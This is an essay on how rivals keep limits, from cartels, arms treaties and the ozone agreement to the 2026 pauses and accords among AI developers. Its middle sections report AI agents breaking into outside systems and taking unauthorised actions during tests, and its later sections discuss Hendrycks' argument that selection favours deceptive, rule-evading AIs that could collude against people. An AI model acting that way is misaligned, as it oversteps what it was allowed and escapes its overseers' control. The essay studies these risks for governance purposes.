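Members of lasting cartels put a lot of effort into watching one another. Some sold all their output through a single agency, and others reported their sales to an outside firm. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had sold less, which cost far less than a price war. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against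 suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may have contributed to these breakups, but cartels already in trouble may also have been more likely to retaliate.

All these figures come from discovered cartels or ones that operated legally. Most estimates put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at 10 to 33%, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, and the hidden ones may last longer.

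### A pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that this could accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. A laboratory that ignored the request might make an important discovery first.

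No one is known to have broken the pause, which lasted until February 1975. That month, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

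The pause was probably easy to keep because it was short, few laboratories had the skills, and a scientist could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it. The incentives changed once there was money to be made. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard team to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the government had not yet approved. They later destroyed the results and started again with approved DNA. Berg wrote in 2008 that once companies dominate a field, it is too late for scientists to settle its rules this way.

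### Which explanations survive the failures?

| Limit | Few parties? | Could rivals see a breach? | Substitute | Penalty for staying out or leaving | Shared shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships, 1922** | Yes, 5 | Mostly | Cruisers | Others could build more | First World War | Held for 14 years |
| **Nuclear tests above ground, 1963** | Yes, 3 at first | Yes | Underground tests | None | Cuban missile crisis | Its founders still keep it |
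| **US and Soviet or Russian missiles, 1972–2026** | Yes, 2 | Yes | More warheads per missile at first | Others could build more | None | Large cuts, but no limits since February 2026 |
| **Biological weapons, 1972** | No | No | Nuclear weapons, for some | None | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
| **Antarctic whaling quotas** | Yes, about 5 | No | Vegetable oils, for some uses | None | None | Blue whales nearly wiped out |
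| **Ozone, 1987** | No | Yes | New chemicals | Loss of trade | Ozone hole | Use down about 99% |
| **INPO, 1979** | Fairly, 26 by 2010 | Yes | None | Loss of insurance | Three Mile Island | Much safer plants |
| **Responsible Care, to 1996** | No, 130 to 160 | Hardly | None | None | Bhopal | Emissions fell no faster than outsiders' |
| **Cartels** | Usually | Varies | None | Seldom any | None | About 5 years on average |
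| **DNA experiments, 1974** | Fairly | Partly | Weakened bacteria, from 1975 | Disapproval | None | Held for 7 months, then became rules |

Limits have not always held better among fewer parties. About five countries hunted whales in the Antarctic and ruined the hunt, while nearly 200 have cut their use of CFCs. Monitoring, which Ostrom emphasized, explains the record better. In the three clearest failures (germ weapons, whales and Responsible Care), rivals could hardly see who was cheating. But visibility didn't stop Japan from leaving the naval treaty or New START from ending. It makes secret cheating harder but does little to keep a party from leaving openly.

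The intention to comply may also explain some of the link, since a government that plans to keep to an agreement has less reason to refuse inspectors. But even an honest government may refuse them for fear of what else they would see. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat may also show a rival where to attack.

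A shared shock can start an agreement but doesn't seem to make it work. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal each frightened an entire industry, but only the nuclear utilities followed up with inspections and serious penalties. Substitutes helped when they did less harm than what they replaced, as when new refrigerants did less damage to the ozone layer. Under the arms agreements, the substitute was often another weapon, so states kept competing by building cruisers, testing underground and adding warheads.

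Penalties on outsiders were strongest in the ozone agreement and INPO, which are also the two clearest successes. Cartels usually lack such penalties, and the entry of new competitors is the most common cause of their collapse. But two cases are weak evidence that penalties caused the success, particularly since the ozone agreement also had breaches that were easy to see, a good substitute and a shared shock.

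These cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and they leave out most of the agreements that rivals never reached, such as the American proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The American figures on ozone support this argument, because the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The battleships are harder to explain this way, since the five navies scrapped ships they had already paid for and that none would have given up alone.

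## What have AI developers done so far?

According to the news report *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories in March 2023 to pause their most advanced work for at least six months, but no leading developer did. OpenAI was the first to announce a pause in training, more than three years later, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

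In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He thinks studying the models of that period to learn how to control later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right, but a company that wanted to continue also had an incentive to believe this.

### Promises with conditions

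In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Firstpost quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," the same reasoning that leads herdsmen to overgraze a commons.

In June, Anthropic made a conditional offer instead. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that they expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. The offer resembles Tit for Tat, except that Anthropic proposed to wait for the others to cooperate first. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what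 starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. None of these arrangements existed, so the offer did not require Anthropic to slow down or pause at the time.

OpenAI argued in the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June, the US government abruptly used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back (Forlini, 2026). In August, officials met the leading companies to discuss a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. They kept the text private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan, 2026).

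In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition to the US government, AI company employees asked for help developing "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The petition lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One signatory, John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

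### Two pauses and what they cost

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. It had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reports that some other research and the work on customer products continued.

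OpenAI said the cost and the delays to its research were great but gave few figures. It did report that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This is an ongoing expense, unlike the two lost weeks.

A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training too. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and it had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. OODA Loop adds that most of this training had resumed when Anthropic disclosed the pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic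 also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features.

Anthropic's pause was therefore mostly over before its rivals heard about it. Fudenberg and Koh showed how hidden progress lets a firm cheat on an agreement to slow down. Hidden restraint is also a problem, because rivals can't reciprocate a slowdown they don't know about. Speaking to Nolan (2026) for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Nolan thinks the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival.

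By early September, these were the only two leading developers to have disclosed a pause. Meta had reported that a model reached outside systems during a test, but Meta, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) do not appear to have announced pauses since. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Chinese developers showed no sign of similar doubts.

### Agreement in September

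Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

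Within nine hours, three rivals had backed him. Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman soon promised to let evaluators into OpenAI as well.

Musk and Hassabis gave up nothing by posting their support. Altman gave up more, because he also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it had so much safety work to do. But this postponed only one source of money. Later that month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

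On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
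3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, so the accord probably demanded little of them. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." OpenAI launched a set of more autonomous products on the day of the signing.

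### Six weeks and fourteen days

Google had fallen behind its rivals when Hassabis endorsed pacing, and it had the most to gain from catching up. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* calls the release long awaited. By 18 November, Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly credited recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Amodei had wanted to slow this process more than any other.

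OpenAI had also released a version of Astra by then. The company had a financial reason to hurry, because its annualised revenue had stayed at about 50 billion dollars for two months, according to The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised 81 billion dollars. Five days later, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models.

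In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced two new restraints on Anthropic. Under one, after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental. If such a model appeared every three months, researchers would be unable to use the newest one for this work about 15% of the time, though they could presumably keep using the previous one.

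Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

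Anthropic's delay is small compared with its recent acceleration. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

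Outsiders also can't tell how much difference the delay made. A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but if they do, a developer loses less by holding back than it does in most models of the race.

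### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier by arguing that a leading company can show that a safe practice is workable and then use competition to spread it. He calls this the "Race to the Top." He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says that after a few people do this, other companies become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

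The best evidence for this is how AI companies came to accept outside evaluators. On 12 September Anthropic agreed to admit them, Altman promised the same within days, and by the end of the month six companies had endorsed some kind of outside check. The accord's version is weaker because auditors need not have the same access as employees. OpenAI's August pause fits the theory less well, because the company was responding to its own accident.

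Practices that attract staff or customers spread most easily, because developers gain at least as much from them as they give up. Delays are harder to spread, and no rival had announced a matching six-week delay by early December.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, so it draws other companies into both races. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls this a poor bargain if the standards at the "top" are still far too low. He also notes that a company in second place can set an example. Amodei concedes this but thinks the leader's example has more force. Mowshowitz also worries a little that applicants will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants them to praise, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

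The dispute depends on the sizes of two effects that multiply. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and Anthropic's example lowers it by a quarter, to 15%. If Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race enough to raise that risk by half, the chance becomes 22.5%, and the world would have been safer without the company. If the extra speed raises the risk by only a tenth, the chance becomes 16.5%, and Anthropic has reduced the risk overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect.

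Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping makes things worse. A rival that believes it is the safer builder can reason the same way.

### Who gains from pacing?

The week before its June call for a way to pause AI development, Anthropic filed confidential papers for its share sale. Investors valued it at 965 billion dollars at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that the timing raised suspicions of hype, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes the coincidence. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the firms they should restrain.

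Pacing could protect the leaders in two ways. If everyone slows down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Safety rules also have fixed costs, which are harder for smaller companies to absorb. A $20 million audit takes 0.04% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require the testing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares.

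Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their talk was "just another bid for regulatory capture." Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge, because it binds no competitor. It doesn't settle what the company's motive is, but that matters less than whether the rules would reduce the danger. A rule can reduce the danger and still favour the company that proposed it, which is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the details.

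### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Competing firms that agree to weaken or delay their products act much like a cartel. US competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not automatically a defence. Amodei calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls for a way to pace development that is both "lawful" and verifiable.

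Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to start work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He and Amodei can both be right, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its safety methods or delay its own model without an agreement with its rivals, but a shared release timetable or a joint cap on computing power is legally much riskier.

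There are two ways around the problem. One is legislation, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement. Amodei's November proposals include laws that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and block the training or release of models whose safety lagged behind their capability. The other is for each company to watch its rivals and decide separately how to respond, which competition law generally allows. Tit for Tat would then be lawful where an explicit agreement might not be, but it works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing.

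### Agreements between states

No American law or agreement would bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks US companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He wants to limit exports to China to preserve that lead, while seeking an agreement with its government. He expects that a ban on narrow uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

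So far the two governments have agreed on much less. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate." The Next Web reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

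### The eight principles, one by one

Ostrom drew her eight design principles from institutions that had lasted for generations, but these arrangements are only months old. Still, the principles help identify what these arrangements lack.

| Principle | On paper | In operation by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Clear boundaries** | The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models | Six companies have signed, none of them Chinese |
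| **2. Rules that fit local conditions** | Amodei proposes stricter requirements for more capable models | OpenAI and Anthropic set such rules for themselves, but the industry has no shared rule |
| **3. A say for users** | The accord's signatories meet to set standards | Large companies have a say, while small laboratories and the public have little |
| **4. Monitoring** | The accord calls for outside auditors | Evaluators have started work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to admit them |
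| **5. Graduated sanctions** | None | None |
| **6. Cheap ways to settle disputes** | None | None |
| **7. A right to organise** | The White House encourages companies to police themselves | Companies can set safety standards, but agreements on speed are legally risky |
| **8. Nested levels** | Board committees, the accord, the Paris Call and the US–China hotline | The levels have little connection, and none of them covers every frontier developer |

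Monitoring has advanced furthest. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed is the sort of fact that rivals need and a company might prefer to hide. But Anthropic's evaluators have access because Anthropic allows it, whereas a guard in Valencia worked for all the farmers on a canal. Karpf compares the evaluators unfavourably with the supervisors who work inside banks, who are required by law and whose findings can lead to heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent if the company they evaluate pays several times their salary, since many will eventually apply to work there.

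The accord also sets no penalty for a signatory that skips an audit or leaves a known fault unrepaired. In June, the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, which was more like closing the canal than fining a farmer a few pennies. Officials may hesitate to use their heaviest measure for a minor breach, and a company that fears this measure has a reason to hide minor breaches.

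There is also no organization responsible for examining developers' records and ruling on their disputes. If OpenAI suspected that Anthropic's six-week delay was only a gap in its normal schedule, it could complain in public or speed up its own work.

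## Do the successes of the past carry over to AI development?

AI developers have no court for their disputes and no scale of fines, but Valencia's farmers had neither until somebody set them up. Some writers think the record of cooperation gives good reason to expect that rivals can build what they need. Their argument has three premises:

1. Cooperators have repeatedly outcompeted defectors in systems of groups within groups.
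2. They did so under conditions that we can identify.
3. Those conditions hold among AI developers, or people can create them there.

### The hopeful case

The journalist Robert Wright gives the boldest version of the first premise in *Nonzero* (2000). He argues that living things, and later societies, grew more complex by finding ways to collect joint gains in non-zero-sum games, where both players can gain or both can lose. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, he expects this to lead eventually to cooperation on a planetary scale. The blurb on Goodreads' *Nonzero* quotes him calling global society "so probable as to inspire wonder," though he stops short of calling it inevitable.

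The Christian Century complained that Wright generalizes too broadly and that his claims of inevitability are contentious. The logic also has a gap, because the prisoner's dilemma is itself a non-zero-sum game, and two herders who both add a cow pass up a joint gain they can both see. So even if slowing down AI would bring a joint gain, people may not cooperate to get it.

Wright's argument therefore needs an account of when people do collect such gains. Wilson, Ostrom and Cox (2013) offer one in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups*, which derives Ostrom's eight principles from multi-level selection. Selection inside a group favours members who do better than the others, and the principles remove ways of doing that at the others' expense. For example, contributors don't fall behind free-riders if rewards match contributions, and a faction can't easily impose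 a rule that helps only itself if rules need general consent. Monitoring and penalties remove much of the remaining temptation, and members can then do well only if the group does. Wilson, Ostrom and Cox think the principles apply at every scale, up to "the global village."

Wilson and a colleague also helped design a programme around the principles for pupils in Binghamton, New York, who had each failed at least three classes in a year. In a randomised comparison, its pupils did far better in state exams than similar pupils elsewhere, and about as well as the average pupil in the district. This is better evidence than a list of old villages, because it doesn't depend on which groups happened to last. But the programme had other features too, such as making lessons enjoyable day to day, and the pupils had a principal and a school district above them, while rival states have no such authority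 over them.

Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur who wrote *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), is hopeful about what people could build but not about what will happen if they don't intervene. Rönn uses "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure that rewards short-sighted, harmful behaviour (in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*) and "Darwinian angel" for one that rewards mutually beneficial cooperation (in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*). He lists the demons at each stage in the evolution of life alongside the adaptations that held them back, such as cancer and the body's defences against it. The last demon on his list is the arms race between countries and companies, and he puts a question mark where the adaptation would be.

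### The pessimists

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is named after an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children in return for power. Goedecke calls it one of this century's most influential pieces of writing for AI researchers. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts fourteen traps in the essay. In one, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each farm's waste costs every farm 1 dollar a month. If every farm runs a filter, which costs 300 dollars a month, each earns 700 dollars a month instead of nothing. But a farm that alone switches its filter off earns 999 dollars.

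That is an ordinary tragedy of the commons, but Alexander also argues that whenever somebody finds a way to compete better by giving up something people value, rivals have to give it up too or disappear. He thinks four things have held this back so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination. Technology weakens the first three. For example, employers have to let their workers sleep, but they wouldn't have to if robots did the work. If Alexander is right, some of the conditions behind past successes are disappearing.

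Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that real people escape many of these traps. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. Nintil points out that a family at dinner could admit that they hate the rule, and then tell their friends, until nobody enforced it. This is a good answer where people only need to learn that others agree with them, as in a stag hunt. It doesn't help the fish farmers much, because they already know that everyone wants a clean lake, and each still gains by switching off the filter.

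In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) considers competition among AI systems rather than among their developers. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions if companies customise many versions, build new systems from old ones and copy whatever works best. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it helps the system spread at other people's expense, even if the system intends no harm.

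Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer the AIs. Kin selection would favour AIs that helped one another. (He states Hamilton's rule backwards here, but his conclusion holds, since the relatedness between a person and an AI is about zero.) AI-only groups would beat mixed groups if the people in the mixed groups slowed them down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument, and counts it as selfish for an AI to help people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

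Developers choose which systems to copy, however, so for now the process is more like Muir's breeding of hens than natural selection. If they copy the agent with the best individual results, they may get one that, like some of the hens, does well at the expense of those around it. They could instead reject any agent they catch breaking a rule, but that would also favour agents that hide their breaches. Competition also limits how selective a developer can be. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent this kind of selection, which makes cooperation between developers more important, though no easier to achieve.

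### The groups nobody can study

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while ignoring those that didn't. *Observer selection effects*, a handout from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard example. In the Second World War, analysts counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from combat. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places did not come back.

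Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that some groups fail so badly that nobody can study them. Suppose 1,000 villages once shared pastures, and 50 of the 200 with guards survived, compared with 10 of the 800 without. Historians who find that 50 of the 60 survivors had guards are right to suspect that guards help, since guards raised the chance of survival from about 1% to 25%. But historians who can study only the survivors can't tell that three quarters of the villages with guards failed anyway.

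The best reply is that researchers have also studied failures. Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* notes that the institutions found in successful cases are usually absent in failed ones. This supports the second premise, because it suggests that the principles make a difference. But we can't use it to work out how likely a new group is to succeed. In the example, guards were usually absent from the failed villages too, since 790 of the 940 had none.

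Rönn applies the same worry to life as a whole. He imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, where a gene for reckless consumption keeps arising and eventually kills everything in the room. If a sixth of the remaining rooms die out in each generation, about one is left after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would think life was safe, because their ancestors had always survived, and Earth may be such a room.

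Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) against the claim that our estimates of risk are biased because nobody could have survived to observe some catastrophes. The inhabitants of the last room might also reason that being alive is some evidence that the gene is rare, because billions of rooms would still have people in them if it were. Philosophers disagree about whether that inference works. Rönn himself suggests another reply, that one reckless species would find it hard to kill every other if life is diverse enough. None of this is much comfort about AI, because we can learn little about a new danger from even an unbiased record of past ones.

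### Only one humanity

Selection between groups requires more than one group, and humanity as a whole is only one. So the between-group term in the Price equation is zero, which leaves only selection within the group, where cheats do better.

Cooperation can still spread within a single group if something makes cooperators do better than cheats. Suppose half of a group cooperates and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example. Each cooperator leaves 2.5 offspring and each cheat leaves 3.5, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 42%. If a penalty reduces each cheat's offspring by 2, to 1.5, the cooperators' share instead rises to about 63%.

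Somebody has to impose the penalty, though. If punishing leaves each cooperator with half an offspring fewer, cooperators still have 2 offspring to a cheat's 1.5. But a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others has 2.5, so punishment may die out. Wilson and colleagues say that explaining how such systems evolved usually requires selection between groups. People can avoid this problem by paying those who punish. Törbel gave its official a share of the fines, and a government can pay inspectors from taxes that everyone owes.

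Companies and countries have different rules for AI development, and a rule that works in one can spread to others. But competition between them rewards good rules only if badly run groups suffer more than others for their own mistakes, and a global catastrophe would hit careful developers as hard as the reckless one that caused it.

### Little time and perhaps no second try

A useful custom takes centuries to spread through war, according to the estimate from New Guinea, and even the fishers at Alanya took years to work out their rota. Amodei warned that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass in minutes, so selection among AIs may be far faster than any change in human customs.

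People can set up an institution much faster than selection can produce one, as the nuclear utilities did when they founded INPO after Three Mile Island. Getting results can take longer, as INPO found at Peach Bottom.

Villages also learned from failures that they survived. Rönn observes that global changes have often followed great catastrophes, but that with existential risks we can't let even one happen. We may be able to learn from smaller accidents instead. Suppose serious but survivable accidents happen once every five years on average, and a final catastrophe once a century. If they occur independently, a survivable accident comes first about 95% of the time. It is a useful warning only if it resembles the catastrophe and people act on it. A system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give no such warning, and Hendrycks expects selection to favour deceptive systems.

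### Does cooperation need a conqueror?

Rönn compares a state that gives up power to a cell that joins a body. Both lose their autonomy, which is why states rarely give up power willingly and why empires usually form through conflict. Anyone who cites bodies and empires as triumphs of cooperation has to accept that their parts lost autonomy.

Alexander's own solution is the most extreme. He wants a superintelligence that shares human values to take charge and permanently suppress all competition. As Goedecke summarizes the reasoning, the only way out of a trap with many players is to have only one player. But somebody would have to get that system's values right before it took over. The plan also gives every developer a reason to race, since each would rather install its own system than live under a rival's.

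Hendrycks prefers an "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs with different goals band together, with human help, against any AI that tries to seize power. He concedes that this would fail if one AI were stronger than the rest combined, and would be catastrophic if the AIs colluded against people.

Rivals sometimes merge without being forced to. Nintil quotes an account of how the rival payment companies behind PayPal and X.com agreed to merge on equal terms in March 2000, because both feared that a financial crash would ruin them before either had won. Nintil admits that the story may be idealised. The two companies were also under the same law, which could hold them to the deal.

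A better reply is that most of the useful precedents involved no merger. The utilities in INPO and the countries that gave up CFCs all remained separate. Human societies have never completed the kind of major transition that produced animals, so AI developers shouldn't need to complete one either. They need enough outside pressure to make them keep a few important promises.

Rönn proposes applying that pressure through suppliers. Forecasters would bet on how much good or harm each company will do, and their bets would determine its score. Anyone who did business with a low-scoring company would lower their own score. TSMC might then stop supplying chips to a reckless AI developer, for fear of losing the machines it buys from ASML. The pressure would start with pension funds, which manage 51 trillion dollars in rich countries. The scheme resembles the penalties on outsiders that helped the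 ozone agreement and INPO. But it is weaker against the worst risks, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out.

### What designers can do that selection cannot

Natural selection cannot prepare for something that hasn't happened yet, but people can. Nintil gives the example of a meteorite on its way to Earth, which people could notice and act to stop. Governments showed this kind of foresight when they limited CFCs to prevent future skin cancers. Foresight is the best answer to the objection that some failures allow no second try, but it works less well when people disagree about the danger, as AI developers do.

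People can also copy an institution without waiting for its rivals to die out, which answers much of the objection about time. Ostrom's villagers often found their rules by trial and error and didn't necessarily know why they worked. Wilson and colleagues think that groups that know why the rules work can skip the trial and error, though they find that groups don't adopt the principles spontaneously. But people can easily copy the wrong part of an institution, such as a code of conduct without the inspections and penalties that made INPO work.

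Verification lets rivals cooperate without being related, trusting one another or becoming a single organisation. If each can check what the others are doing, they may discover a breach before it does much harm. This eases the fear that cooperation requires one rival to conquer the others, though they still have to agree to let inspectors in.

Finally, people can bind themselves in advance through laws, contracts and penalties that take effect when somebody cheats. These commitments can favor cooperation within a single group, as competition between groups did in evolution, so they are the main answer to the objection that there is only one humanity. They work better for companies than for powerful states, which can usually leave an agreement they no longer like.

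Having these abilities doesn't resolve the survivorship objection, because groups that had all of them have failed. The countries that hunted whales in the Antarctic could foresee that the whales would run out and had quotas and inspectors, but for decades each country inspected its own ships.
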